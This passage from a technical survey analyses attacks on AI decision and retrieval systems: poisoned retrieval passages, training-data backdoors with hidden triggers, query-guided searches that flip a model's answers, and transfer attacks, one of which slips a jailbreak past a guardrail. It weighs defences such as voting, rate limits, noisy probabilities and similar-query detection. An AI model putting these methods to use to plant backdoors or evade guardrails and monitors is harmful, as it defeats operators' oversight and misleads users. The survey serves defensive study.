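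However, the test always gave the filter two planted and two genuine passages, so it always had genuine passages to keep. Edemacu and colleagues also tested only PoisonedRAG, and the attacker didn't know about the filter. The result seems to depend heavily on the word-matching rule. In a test on MS-MARCO with GPT-4, counting only identical words, not similar ones, raised the attack's success rate from 9% to 26%. A stricter threshold reduced it to 5%, but accuracy fell from 84% to 62% because the filter also discarded genuine passages. A MIRAGE document, which contains its false claim within a long, otherwise normal text, would probably be a harder test.

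### Near-duplicates and longer lists of passages

Removing near-duplicates should hinder an attacker who plants the same text many times. It takes little computation, but Edemacu and colleagues consider it too weak to be reliable and don't measure its effect. It can't stop an attacker who needs only one document. An attacker who knows about it can also vary the wording, and earlier tests by Bara showed that similar wording is a poor guide to whether reports share a source.

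Removing duplicates could even help the attacker. A MIRAGE document closely imitates a genuine one, so a system that treats the two as duplicates and keeps the newer version would delete the genuine document. Removing genuine documents that repeat each other would also take away the corroboration that lowered the false-answer rate from 78% to 63%.

Selecting more documents, another common suggestion, did not make the system safer in Chen and colleagues' tests on BioASQ. The theory is that genuine evidence will dilute the planted document, and when the search selected that document, the false-answer rate did fall, from 78% with five selected documents to 68% with ten and 63% with twenty. But a longer list is more likely to include the planted document. The search selected it 76% of the time with five documents, 86% with ten and 95% with twenty. Multiplying the two rates gives an overall false-answer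 rate of 59% with five or ten documents and 60% with twenty, with no change needed from the attacker.

### Voting across passages

In all these set-ups, the model reads the selected passages together, so one persuasive document can outweigh several less persuasive ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a system called RobustRAG, which divides the passages into groups, has the model answer from each group alone, and then combines the answers.

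Suppose the search selects five passages about the well, and the model answers from each one separately and takes the most common answer. If two passages are planted, "contaminated" beats "clean" by three votes to two. If three are planted, "clean" wins. Each passage counts once, however persuasive it is, so the attacker needs a majority of the selected passages.

Suppose there are three genuine passages and two planted ones, and each genuine passage independently adds a vote for the right answer with probability 0.8 and otherwise adds no vote. The right answer then beats the two planted votes only if all three genuine passages add a vote, which has probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

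| Planted passages out of five | Right answer wins | Tie | False answer wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.3% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 2 | 51.2% | 38.4% | 10.4% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

If the system declines to answer after a tie, an attacker with two planted passages can cause a refusal more than a third of the time, which is a success if the goal was to stop people getting an answer. In the main BioASQ test, only one document held the right answer, so once the search had selected the planted document, a vote could at best tie one to one. Voting protects questions that several genuine documents answer, and obscure questions are usually not among them.

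Selecting more passages helps once there is a vote. With fifteen passages, an attacker must have planted eight of them to be sure of winning. The benefit is limited because passages further down the list are less likely to contain the answer.

Counting votes is simple when the answers come from a fixed list, but free-text answers rarely match word for word. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine them. The system can extract keywords from each answer and have the model write a final answer from the most frequent ones. Or it can combine the model's next-word predictions from the separate groups at each step as it writes the answer.

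A typed decision model can estimate a probability from each passage separately. If three genuine passages give probabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 that the water is unsafe, and two planted ones give 0.01 each, the average is 0.54 but the median is 0.85. Two planted passages out of five cannot push the median outside the range of the genuine ones. However, the median ignores how independent evidence adds up. Starting from even odds, three independent reports that would each justify a probability of 80% together justify 98%, but their median is still 80%.

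Voting is one of the few defences with a guarantee against an attacker who knows exactly how it works. Its "certified accuracy" is the share of questions it provably answers correctly whatever the planted passages contain, provided their number stays within a set limit. Xu and colleagues report certified accuracy of 69% to 71% on one set of multiple-choice questions and 31% to 38% on the open-ended version. These figures are lower bounds, so accuracy under an actual attack could be higher. Few of the other defences in the survey had been tested against attackers who knew about them.

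Answering from five passages separately takes five model calls, and combining free-text answers may take another. Separation also prevents the model from connecting facts in different documents. If one record names the laboratory that tested the well and another says the laboratory had lost its licence, neither alone shows the test was invalid. Grouping related passages would help, but one planted passage could then corrupt its group's vote.

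An attacker who knows about the vote will try to plant more documents. Giving each source one vote would make this harder, but only if the attacker can't invent new sources.

### Poisoned training documents

A language model that doesn't look anything up still relies on the documents in its training corpus as evidence. Researchers had usually described an attack on this corpus by the percentage the attacker controls, such as 0.1%. For a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the attacker would have to write about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each to reach that percentage, which makes the attack seem difficult.

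In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that the attack worked with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100, at every model size they tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The team, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models and trained the larger ones on proportionally more clean text. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

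The researchers tested only a narrow behaviour, known in security as a backdoor. The poisoned documents trained the model to produce gibberish after a particular trigger phrase and to behave normally otherwise. The researchers chose gibberish because they could measure it without further training, and the result does not directly show whether poisoned documents can plant a false belief.

The number of poisoned examples also mattered much more than their share of the training data for two other behaviours. A 6.9-billion-parameter model learned to switch from English to German after a trigger. In fine-tuning, the later training that turns a model into an assistant, an 8-billion-parameter model learned to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000 barely changed how many poisoned examples this took. Without the trigger, or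 with a similar-looking one, the model still refused such requests, so ordinary safety tests would probably miss the backdoor.

Bayes' rule may explain why the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant. A model can learn what follows a trigger phrase only from documents that contain it. If all 250 of those continue with gibberish, a reasoner who started with no opinion would put the chance of gibberish next time at 251/252, or 99.6%, however many other documents the corpus held. But the same calculation gives 99% for 100 documents, which were not enough in the experiments, so the threshold has more to do with how networks learn than with the strength of the evidence. Souly and colleagues suspect that the model needs a certain number of training steps that include poisoned text.

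If this explanation is right, the finding shouldn't carry over to well-documented facts. If a subject were covered by 10,000 genuine documents, 250 planted ones would make up only about 2% of the total. Facts about one town's well, which might appear in three genuine documents, would be much more vulnerable to false claims.

It is also unclear whether such backdoors would last in a finished product. Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German-switching backdoor, and the speed depended on how the poisoned examples had been mixed in. Souly and colleagues did not test whether backdoors planted in the original training data survive realistic safety training, and they call earlier findings on this inconclusive.

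Getting the documents into a corpus seems to be the easier part of the attack. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, which would poison about 0.27% of a typical training corpus. This is more than a thousand times the share that was enough to poison the largest model.

Deleting a false document from a searchable collection protects the next person who asks, but deleting it from a training corpus does not repair a model that has already learned from it. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note about more capable future systems, therefore recommends combining tamper-proof records of all training data with filtering before training and audits afterwards.

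The Scientist AI records who said what, which might let the predictor discount a planted page about the well. The trigger documents are a different problem, because those pages do contain gibberish after the phrase. An ideal reasoner would learn this fact about the pages and still answer questions normally. The models in these experiments instead reproduced the pattern in their own output. It is not yet known whether a network trained on labelled claims would do the same.

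## Attackers who learn from repeated queries, and limits on querying

Someone who plants a document may never query the AI, but an attacker with black-box access can send an input, read the answer, and keep revising the input until the attack works. A service can respond by limiting how often people can ask, charging more, revealing less in each answer, or looking for runs of suspiciously similar inputs.

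### Independent guesses and guided search

Suppose each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 72 tries has a 51.5% chance of succeeding at least once. If each try has a one-in-a-million chance, 72 tries give the attacker only about a 0.007% chance, and an even chance requires roughly 693,000 tries.

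Guided search can be much faster because the attacker keeps any partial progress. A lock with six dials of ten digits each has a million combinations, and a thief who can only test whole combinations may have to try them all. But if each dial clicks at the right digit, the thief can set the dials one at a time in at most 60 tries. An AI's answers can give the attacker similar hints. Unlike the dials, though, changes to a real input can affect each other, so one that helps on its own can hurt in combination with another. A search may also get stuck where no small change helps.

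### What a probability reveals that a label hides

Suppose a forger submits a fake invoice to a typed decision model, which returns probabilities of 0.93 for "reject" and 0.07 for "approve". The forger changes the invoice, and "approve" rises to 0.12. A second change lowers it to 0.05, so the forger keeps the first change, undoes the second and tries another. If the service had returned only the word "reject", all three replies would have been the same, and the forger could not have told which change helped.

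*Dashed Line Defense* (Fu, Guo and Luo, 2026) describes this kind of search using the margin, which is the probability of the original answer minus that of its strongest rival. In the example, the margin starts at 0.86, falls to 0.76 after the first change, and would rise to 0.90 after the second. The attacker keeps changes that lower the margin and succeeds once it drops below zero.

A yes-or-no label carries at most one bit. Tang and Zheng report that Jev rounds its probabilities to a grid of 100 values, which could carry up to 6.6 bits. Jev's output also varies slightly between identical requests, but only about 1% of decisions changed in the two tests they cite, so the variation hardly disrupts an attacker's search.

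Attackers can still search using labels alone. They typically start from an input that already gets the wrong answer and gradually make it more like the original. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) says that such attacks often need up to tens of thousands of queries. Successful attacks that used probabilities took between 112 and 546 queries on average against a small image classifier in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026). In *LBA*, Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026) developed a label-only method for text that works with few queries by learning which earlier changes flipped the answer. They considered label-only attacks more realistic because most commercial services don't return probabilities, but typed decision models return them by design.

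Customers have good reason to want the same probabilities that attackers use as a guide. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (Laskar, Fu and TN, 2026) found that Jev identified a customer's intent correctly 78.7% of the time overall, but 97.1% of the time when it gave its answer a probability of at least 0.9. A call centre can act on those high-probability answers automatically and send the rest to a stronger model.

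### JevBreak's attacks on seven models

In *JevBreak*, Birur, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how well guided search works against typed decision models. They took 240 records from 16 tasks, such as routing complaints, classifying contract clauses and judging whether a suspected password in code was real. The records had 990 possible wrong answers in total, and the researchers tried to make each of seven models choose every one. They could add text to one field of a record, but couldn't alter the original evidence, the question or the options.

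The first attack tried nine fixed texts, with one query per attempt and no adaptation. The second was a guided search that used the returned probabilities and could send up to 256 queries for each wrong answer. The success rates below count only cases that the model got right before the attack.

| Model | Accuracy before attack | Fixed text, average success | Guided search, success | Records where every wrong answer was reachable |
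|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jev 1.14 | 99.2% | 6.3% | 31.6% | 20.2% |
| Jev 1.13 | 98.3% | 7.5% | 36.6% | 21.9% |
| strands-2B | 90.4% | 8.8% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| clef | 95.4% | 16.1% | 69.1% | 37.6% |
| decider-4b | 90.8% | 9.9% | 78.9% | 58.5% |
| gpt-6-luna | 95.0% | 20.9% | 88.2% | 77.2% |
| GLiNER2.5 | 65.0% | 33.1% | 99.4% | 98.1% |

The median successful search took between 17 and 72 queries, depending on the model, and cost between 0.2 and 2 cents. The searches against all seven models cost $32.27 in total, but three of the models ran on the researchers' own computers, so they had no query charges.

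A model's accuracy without an attack was a poor guide to how well it resisted one. Strands-2B and decider-4b were almost equally accurate before the attack, but guided search succeeded about 22 percentage points more often against decider-4b. The two Jev versions were the hardest to attack, especially on long lists of options. On records with at least five wrong answers, attackers could steer the Jev versions to every wrong answer in only one or two of 105 cases, compared with 66 of 103 for gpt-6-luna.

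The results also show why the formula for independent tries can mislead. If every query to Jev 1.14 had an independent 6.3% chance of success, at least one of 72 queries would succeed 99% of the time. Guided search was allowed more than three times as many queries but succeeded in only 31.6% of cases. The chance of success varies between cases, from almost certain to none, so an average success rate doesn't give p for any particular case.

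Attacks succeeded much less often when the original evidence firmly settled the answer. On three tasks where the complaint or contract clause determined the answer, attacks on Jev succeeded 3% to 9% of the time. On a task that asked which file a software fix had changed, attacks succeeded 83% to 100% of the time on every model. Several files could be plausible there, so the added text did not have to contradict anything in the record. An exact reasoner that took the added text as genuine evidence might also have changed its answer, so some of these successes may reflect false evidence more than approximation error.

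Birur and colleagues work for Enkrypt AI, an AI security vendor owned by the software company Anaconda, so they have a commercial interest in alarming results. Each task had only 15 records. The gap between fixed text and guided search also reflects three changes at once, because the guided attacks used text tailored to the record, more queries and feedback from probabilities. Results for the fixed texts varied a lot around their averages, and one of the nine texts succeeded on 68.2% of gpt-6-luna's cases without any search.

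Other tests also found that searching helps attackers. In *FlipJev* (2026), common fixed injections changed none of Jev's correct decisions, but a guided search flipped confident ones in about two minutes per input. In *DecisionRobust* (2026), the most successful text-editing method also used the most queries, although the comparison didn't allow every method the same number.

### Confidence thresholds under guided search

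An attack on an automated service may also need to get past its confidence threshold. In JevBreak, a threshold of 0.85 worked fairly well for four of the seven models, including both versions of Jev. The search could change only 0.3% to 4.9% of their confident decisions to a wrong answer that was also above the threshold. The share was about one in five for decider-4b and gpt-6-luna, and nearly nine in ten for GLiNER2.5. The search stopped as soon as it had the wrong answer, without trying to raise that answer's probability, so an attacker who aimed for high confidence would probably do better.

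An attacker who can't get an invoice approved could still overload the human reviewers. Of the confident decisions that the attack failed to change, between 66% and 91% fell below the 0.85 confidence threshold and would have gone to review. Raising the threshold catches more false answers but also makes it easier to overload the reviewers.

Attackers don't always need a guided search. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested a small search that got past a confidence check on 98% to 100% of news articles on three language models. A text written without any queries did almost as well.

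### One model behind two interfaces

Birur and colleagues also attacked gpt-6-luna through two interfaces. OpenAI's Decisions interface returned a probability for every option. The chat interface returned only a letter, so the attackers asked each question nine times and used each option's share of the answers as a rough probability.

| Interface | Guided search, success | Every wrong answer reachable | Cost per success |
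|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions | 88.2% | 77.2% | 0.7 cents |
| Chat, no reasoning | 76.5% | 45.2% | 4.8 cents |
| Chat, high reasoning effort | 59.9% | 33.1% | 6.0 cents |

The two interfaces differed in whether they returned probabilities, but also in their hidden instructions and calibration, in whether the model saw the option names that appeared in the attack text, and in whether the attackers relied on one nearly repeatable answer or nine random ones. The experiment can't separate the effects of these differences, so it doesn't show that hiding the probabilities made the chat interface safer. The only evidence that both interfaces used the same model is that they reported the same model name.

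The chat attack doesn't show what happens with labels alone either, because nine random answers roughly reveal the probabilities. A fair test would run the same search on the same interface with the same budget, once with probabilities and once without. Birur and colleagues say they did not run this test.

They do offer some indirect evidence. In some cases, the wrong answer started below 1% and another answer at 99% or higher, which left the search with very little information to guide it. On Jev 1.13, the attack succeeded in 26% of these cases, compared with 62% of the others. The rates were 11% and 60% on strands-2B, and 47% and 70% on clef. However, these were also the cases where the model was surest of its answer, so they would probably be harder for any attacker. On gpt-6-luna, the success rate was almost the same in both groups.

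### Daily limits and extra accounts

If each account is limited to *r* queries a day, an attacker with *a* accounts needs *N* / (*r* × *a*) days, rounded up, to make *N* queries. At ten queries a day, a 72-query attack takes eight days with one account, or one day with eight. The attacker can use the results from one account when querying from another. Identity checks could make each extra account harder to get.

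The same limit is a serious obstacle to a larger attack. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) reports that attacks on image classifiers need between a thousand and a million queries. The table compares attacks of different sizes.

| Queries needed | Ten a day, one account | Ten a day, 100 accounts | 100 a minute, one account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 8 days | 1 day | Under a minute |
| 10,000 | 2.7 years | 10 days | 1 hour 40 minutes |
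| 1,000,000 | 274 years | 2.7 years | 7 days |

The last column is closer to the limits that companies set. Atlassian's *Forge LLM limits* gives a limit of 100 requests a minute for each installation of an app. Mistral AI's *How do API rate limits work and how do I increase them?* describes limits on requests per second and on tokens per minute and per month, meant to keep the service reliable and fair. Such limits stop one customer from overloading the system, but they were not meant to stop a search of 72 queries. Birur and colleagues point out that even 60 queries spread over a day can look like ordinary traffic.

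A limit of ten queries a day would make the service useless to many honest customers. The recruitment marketplace that scores 6,000 candidates for each role would need 600 days to score the candidates for one role. It would be better for the customer to limit how often an outsider can resubmit the same case, since a supplier, for example, rarely has a good reason to send the same invoice 20 times.

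In JevBreak, between 52% and 79% of the successful searches needed more than 18 queries on every model except GLiNER2.5. A strict limit of 18 queries per case would have stopped those but let the rest through, and an attacker who knew about the limit would plan the 18 queries more carefully. A limit of two or three should stop far more, although an attacker whose first text works needs only one query.

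This kind of limit relies on the system recognising that two submissions are the same case. If the supplier can open a second account and change the invoice number, the count may start again.

### Prices

Higher prices have the same weakness as daily limits. The three commercial decision services in Laskar and colleagues' comparison charged between $0.09 and $0.23 per 1,000 requests. At those prices, 72 queries cost less than two cents, and even a million cost only $90 to $230.

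Suppose a forged invoice is worth $100 to the attacker. To make a 72-query search unprofitable, the service would have to charge about $1.39 per query, roughly 6,000 times the highest of those prices. Scoring 6,000 job candidates would then cost an honest customer $8,333 instead of $1.38.

A service could instead charge only for repeated submissions of the same case, with the first few free. Honest users would pay little, but the service would again have to recognise repeats. A fee is also unlikely to deter someone who wants to sabotage a plant or can pay with a stolen account.

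### Coarser, noisier or misleading probabilities

A service can also make each answer less informative. The simplest way is to round the probabilities, but rounding to two decimal places, as Jev and gpt-6-luna do, did not prevent the attacks in JevBreak. When rounding hides a change in one option's probability, an attacker may still see changes in the others. Returning only the label hides the probabilities, unless the label varies randomly when the same question is repeated, since an attacker could then estimate the probabilities by counting labels.

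Another defence is to add random noise to the probabilities. Lee and colleagues consider this an easy defence against attacks that rely on the probabilities, but Javeri and colleagues object that an attacker can average the noise away. Both are partly right. Averaging k independent replies reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so a tenfold reduction takes 100 replies. If the attacker needs that reduction at every step, a 72-query attack becomes a 7,200-query attack. This would cost at most $1.66 at the prices above, so noise alone would not stop it. At ten queries a day, however, the attack would take one account 720 days. Noise and query limits are therefore much stronger together than either is alone.

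Javeri and colleagues propose a defence that keeps the top answer but alters the probabilities to mislead the attacker's search. Without a defence, six attacks on a small image classifier succeeded 80% to 99% of the time within 1,000 queries. With the defence, they succeeded 1% to 39% of the time, and the classifier's accuracy didn't change. Attackers who adapted their methods to the defence still succeeded about 30% of the time on a second model, compared with 36% and 41% against two rival defences.

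The altered probabilities are much less useful to honest customers. In a test on 1,000 images, the absolute changes to the probabilities added up to an average of 0.58 per image. Probability taken from one option has to go to another, so the system moved about 29 percentage points of probability per image. A change of that size could turn 0.95 into 0.66, so a customer with a confidence threshold of 0.85 couldn't rely on the result.

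Fu and colleagues' defence changes the reported margin in small, uneven steps, so that an attacker's real progress sometimes looks like a setback. It limits how far the margin can move and leaves the top answer unchanged. They developed it after breaking an earlier defence of the same kind, under which the classifier's accuracy during attacks fell from 61.7% to 41.5% once the attacker adapted. They note that their method does not hinder an attacker who uses only labels.

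The conflict between giving customers precise probabilities and hiding them from attackers matters less when the attacker isn't the customer. A company can keep the exact probabilities for its own threshold and tell a supplier only whether an invoice has passed, which takes little from the supplier and nothing from the company. The conflict is harder to avoid when the attacker has bought direct access to the model, because the service can't give honest customers precise probabilities without also giving them to the attacker.

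### Detecting similar queries across accounts

In a guided search, each input is usually a slightly changed version of an earlier one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) proposed detecting attacks by looking for these similar inputs across the sequence of queries, instead of judging each input on its own.

Li and colleagues' Blacklight system made the idea practical for services with millions of queries. It rounds an image's pixel values, divides them into short overlapping segments, converts each segment into a hard-to-reverse code, and keeps 50 of these codes as the image's fingerprint. Nearly identical images share most of their codes, while unrelated images share very few. Blacklight compares each new fingerprint with stored ones from all accounts and flags the query if enough codes match.

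In Li and colleagues' tests, Blacklight flagged most attacks after two to six queries. One type of attack took more queries to flag, but fewer than 40 on average. When the system rejected every flagged query, none of the attacks succeeded, even though some could use up to 100,000 queries. With an earlier detector, 78% to 100% of attacks had succeeded.

Li and colleagues chose to reject queries instead of banning accounts. A banned attacker can continue from another account, and a wrongly banned customer loses the whole service. Comparing queries across all accounts also removes much of the advantage of opening more accounts. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that a related defence against copying a model through its answers forced attackers to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model.

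Blacklight clears its fingerprints every day or two because storage is limited. An attacker can wait for each reset, but this slows the attack. If a detector that resets daily flagged an attack between its second and sixth query, the attacker would get one to five useful answers a day. A 72-query attack would then take 15 to 72 days, however many accounts the attacker had.

Honest queries can also resemble each other. A surveillance camera sends thousands of nearly identical frames, and invoices from one supplier may differ only in the date and the amount. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) points out that comparing queries one pair at a time leads to false alarms, and proposes analysing the pattern across many queries.

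Lee and colleagues also use the fact that an attacker's next query depends on the classifier's last answer, whereas a camera's next frame does not. Their detector first finds groups of similar queries, then checks whether the probabilities returned for them follow a pattern over time. It caught every attack sequence in their tests and wrongly flagged at most 6% of harmless ones. The best earlier system they compared caught 97% and wrongly flagged 42%. As with Magnet's false alarms, 6% is too high for automatic bans.

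Attackers have weakened several earlier systems by adapting to this kind of detection, so these success rates would probably be lower against a well-informed attacker.

It is also unclear how well the results carry over to text. Li and colleagues left text to future work, and Lee and colleagues designed their similarity measure for images. The queries in JevBreak should be easy to match in one respect, because each contains the whole original record and differs only in the added text. But an honest customer might also ask ten different questions about the same record, or recheck a contract after each small edit. A detector for typed decision models would have to distinguish such customers from attackers within about 17 queries to stop even half of the successful attacks on the weakest models. It would also miss any attack developed entirely on another system, because the target would receive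 only the finished input.

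## Attacks developed on one system and used on another

A forger who may submit each invoice only once can still practise on a different model for as long as it takes, then send the company the finished invoice. This is a transfer attack, an attack developed on one system and used unchanged on another. The attacker controls the surrogate model that stands in for the target, so the company can't count, price or inspect the practice queries. The chance of success with a single query to the target is

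P(success) = P(search succeeds on the surrogate) × P(result works on the target | it worked on the surrogate)

If the search succeeds for 80% of invoices and 40% of those successes carry over to the target system, the forger gets 32% of the invoices approved at the first attempt. A limit of ten queries a day or three submissions per invoice doesn't change that figure.

The surrogate can even be the model the target uses. Many applications share one typed decision model and differ only in the question they ask it, so an attacker can open an ordinary account and develop the attack there. In *FlipJev*, a search on ten documents produced a short text that, when added to other documents of the same kind, turned 43% of Jev's correct answers into wrong ones. Such a search could take about 50,000 queries. That would take nearly 14 years through one account on the target at ten queries a day, but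 under an hour on the attacker's own account at the speed *FlipJev* reports.

### Why one input can mislead several models

A simple case shows what transfer depends on. Suppose two networks estimate a pressure from the same 900 readings, each by a weighted sum, and the attacker knows only the first network's weights. The attacker shifts the readings in the direction that moves the first estimate most. The second estimate then moves by

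size of the change × length of the second network's weights × similarity

where the similarity is 1 if the two lists of weights point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. With a change of 0.1 and weights of length 30, as in the earlier example, the first estimate moves by 3. If the similarity is 0.6, the second moves by 1.8. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, it typically moves by only about 0.1, no more than random noise would cause.

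Similar factors seem to matter for language models, even though they are not weighted sums. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, found that a jailbreak transfers better if it is strong on the model where the attacker developed it, and if that model and the target model represent text in similar ways internally.

Models are likely to be similar because their developers train them on much of the same web text and build many of them from the same network. *Same Facts, Different Decision* (Wang, Chi and Jiang, 2026) tested five open decision models, four of which were built on a version of Qwen, Alibaba's family of open language models. Even separately trained networks may learn similar features, because the same patterns help them predict text.

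Some attacks can transfer between systems that have very little in common. A model that judges insurance claims has to consider explanations, since honest claims contain them. A plausible but flawed explanation exploits this, so it may mislead models with quite different internals, as well as tired human claims handlers.

### JevAdvBench's searched attacks

*JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark released in September and revised in October, provides the most detailed measurements of transfer between typed decision models. It has 862 questions from 71 scenarios, such as sorting support requests, moderating posts and checking an AI agent's actions. The researchers attacked these questions with twelve methods, which variously reword the evidence, add an argument, plant a command, rearrange the request or add deceptive options. For most methods, a language model proposed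 edits and used Jev's answers to improve them, with a limit of 64 to 256 queries per question.

An edit that changes the right answer doesn't reveal a weakness in the model, so Hu and colleagues kept only the 5,586 of 7,802 edited requests whose right answer seemed unchanged. Language models judged most of the edits. Edits that only reordered the options or evidence needed no review because they can't change the right answer, and a fixed rule removed extra options that repeated the right one. The selection made a large difference for some methods. Adding options that nearly match the right one appeared to succeed 38.4% of the time before the review but only 8.3% afterwards, mostly because many of the new options were also correct.

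The attacks turned 46.3% of Jev's correct decisions into wrong ones. When the researchers sent the unedited requests again, only 0.17% of the answers were wrong, so random variation explains almost none of the effect. The quality of the review is a larger source of uncertainty, because its first stage agreed with another model's judgement in only 75% of 52 selected cases. A stricter count that treats every removed edit as a failed attack gives 32.3%.

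On a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, the first proposed edit flipped 13.1% of decisions and the full search flipped 43.2%. The search had flipped 29.0% within 24 queries, which was more than half of its gain over the first edit.

Hu and colleagues then sent the edited requests once to each of eight open models, without further search. The edits flipped between 34.0% and 51.7% of these models' correct decisions. The set included edits that had failed on Jev, so these figures don't measure the share of successful attacks that carried over. The table shows how much the results depended on the method.

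| Change to the request | Flipped on Jev, after search | Flipped on the eight open models |
|---|---|---|
| Altered characters | 24.1% | 7–13% |
| Synonyms | 9.1% | 3–10% |
| Reworded sentence | 8.0% | 5–14% |
| Irrelevant background | 67.4% | 48–87% |
| Somebody's opinion | 57.5% | 54–91% |
| Flawed argument | 77.2% | 55–96% |
| Direct command | 92.0% | 53–90% |
| Fake administrator's notice | 86.1% | 44–88% |
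| Command in an option's description | 21.1% | 13–64% |
| Options in a new order | 2.4% | 0–5% |
| Evidence in a new order | 72.0% | 6–50% |
| Deceptive extra options | 8.3% | 17–84% |

Added background, opinions, arguments and most commands carried over well. Altered characters did not. On Jev, a successful search for them took a median of 578 queries, and it seems to have found quirks of that particular model. (The result for reordered evidence is less reliable, because only 25 questions qualified on Jev.)

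Hu and colleagues compared the first proposals with the full search only on Jev, so it is unclear how much of the transfer came from the search and how much any reasonably written argument or command would have achieved. An attacker might need even less preparation than the experiment involved.

Ordinary consistency tests don't identify the models that resist these attacks. Open-Jev-9B had the best score on Feng's consistency benchmark, JevBench, but the transferred attacks flipped 45.5% of its correct decisions.

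### Flawed arguments and direct commands

Many defences against prompt injection look for instructions to the model. A flawed argument contains no instruction to detect, only a bad reason why the evidence supports the wrong answer. When Hu and colleagues applied a keyword filter for commands, it caught 17 of the 536 arguments, or about 3%. The remaining arguments still flipped 77.6% of decisions. A filter strict enough to remove all the arguments would also remove honest customers' explanations.

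The 92.0% success rate for direct commands seems to conflict with *FlipJev*, where common injected commands changed none of Jev's correct answers in 10,240 tests. Those commands were fixed in advance, while JevAdvBench searched for ones suited to each question. But about a quarter of JevAdvBench's planted commands worked at the first attempt, so the choice of questions and the tailored wording probably matter too. Operators who test a service only with well-known commands could easily conclude, wrongly, that it is safe.

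Wang and colleagues tested arguments under tighter rules. Their attack adds up to ten comments, which the application labels as coming from outside, and a separate model rejects any comment that states a new fact about the case. The attack flipped 34.7% of Jev's correct decisions, or 30.1% after an independent model rechecked the successful comments. A rival attack that allowed new facts flipped 56.6%, but 99 of its 125 successes added facts. Many of those flips may therefore reflect false evidence, which can't explain flips caused by comments without new facts.

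Wang and colleagues ran the same attack on five open models, with a new search for each, and flipped 47% to 67% of correct decisions. The method therefore carries over to other models, but the experiment doesn't show that comments found for one model would work on another.

Hu and colleagues also tried one of their arguments on Agentgateway, an open-source program that screens requests before they reach a language model. Its guardrail uses Jev to score each request from 0 to 3 for signs of a jailbreak, and rejects anything that scores 2 or more. A well-known jailbreak scored 2.5 on its own, but with the argument inserted it scored about 1.8 and got through in all three trials. The researchers had found the argument while attacking a different question, then selected it by testing candidates on their own copy of the guardrail. A query limit on the real gateway would not have hindered this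 preparation. Because this is one selected case, it shows that such an attack is possible but not how often it would work.

The study tested no defence against arguments, so it gives no estimate of how much any particular countermeasure would help.

### Wrong answers above a threshold of 0.8

TypeSafe's example of routing by confidence uses a threshold of 0.8. Hu and colleagues tested that threshold on the questions that Jev had answered correctly and confidently before the attack, excluding yes-or-no questions, for which Jev gives no separate confidence score. Without an attack, 99.4% of the answers stayed above the threshold, and none of those was wrong.

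Under attack, 58.7% of the answers stayed above it, and 23.5% of these were wrong. Out of 1,000 attacked requests, the service would therefore act on 587 without review, get 138 of those wrong, and send the other 413 to staff.

The 13.8% is an average over all twelve methods, including several that hardly work. An attacker would pick a more effective one. With flawed arguments, 33.3% of answers stayed above the threshold and 81.6% of those were wrong, so about 27% of attacked requests led to a wrong automatic action. With direct commands, about 41% did.

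A threshold of 0.99 reduced the average to about 3%, but only 37.7% of attacked answers passed it. The effect of a threshold also varies between models. At 0.8, the transferred attacks caused wrong automatic actions in 2.5% of requests on Kev-4B and 33.3% on Decider-4B. Birur and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.85 worked fairly well for Jev, but they used different tasks and a different search, so neither study's figure is a safe estimate for a particular service. An operator would have to test the threshold on its own questions, using attacks designed to produce confident mistakes.

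### Evidence that transfer can be weak

Attacks sometimes fail to transfer even between two uses of the same model. Birur and colleagues took attacks that had worked on gpt-6-luna through one interface and replayed them through its other interface, where only 28.0% worked. Gloeckler and colleagues attacked small inference networks and found that different designs tended to be weakest on different inputs.

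*FlipJev* also reports mixed results for transfer between tasks on Jev. In the best case, a text found with questions about computer science papers flipped 90% to 100% of correct answers on five other tasks, including news and patents. Over all 72 pairs of tasks, the average was 18%, and only 11 pairs reached 50%. The texts also depended on particular words in a particular order, and altered versions flipped at most 4% of documents.

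The older evidence on jailbreaks is also mixed. *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models* (2026) cites early jailbreaks, developed on two open models, that worked more than 45% of the time on GPT-4 and Claude-1 and more than 85% on GPT-3.5. *FlipJev* cites a later study of 13 open models in which the same kind of attack transferred poorly and inconsistently.

This gives less protection against an attacker who can try many targets. Someone with one invoice and one possible victim can't rely on an 18% chance, especially if a failed attempt would lead to an investigation. But a fraudster who sends similar invoices to ten companies could expect about two successes at that rate. Services that use the same model with similar questions would be more exposed than this average suggests.

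### Copying a model through its answers

If attacks transfer better between similar models, an attacker can improve transfer by making the surrogate more like the target. The attacker sends ordinary inputs to the target, records the answers, and trains the surrogate to reproduce them. Developers call this distillation and routinely use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models. The attacker can then use the copy to search for attacks as often as they like.

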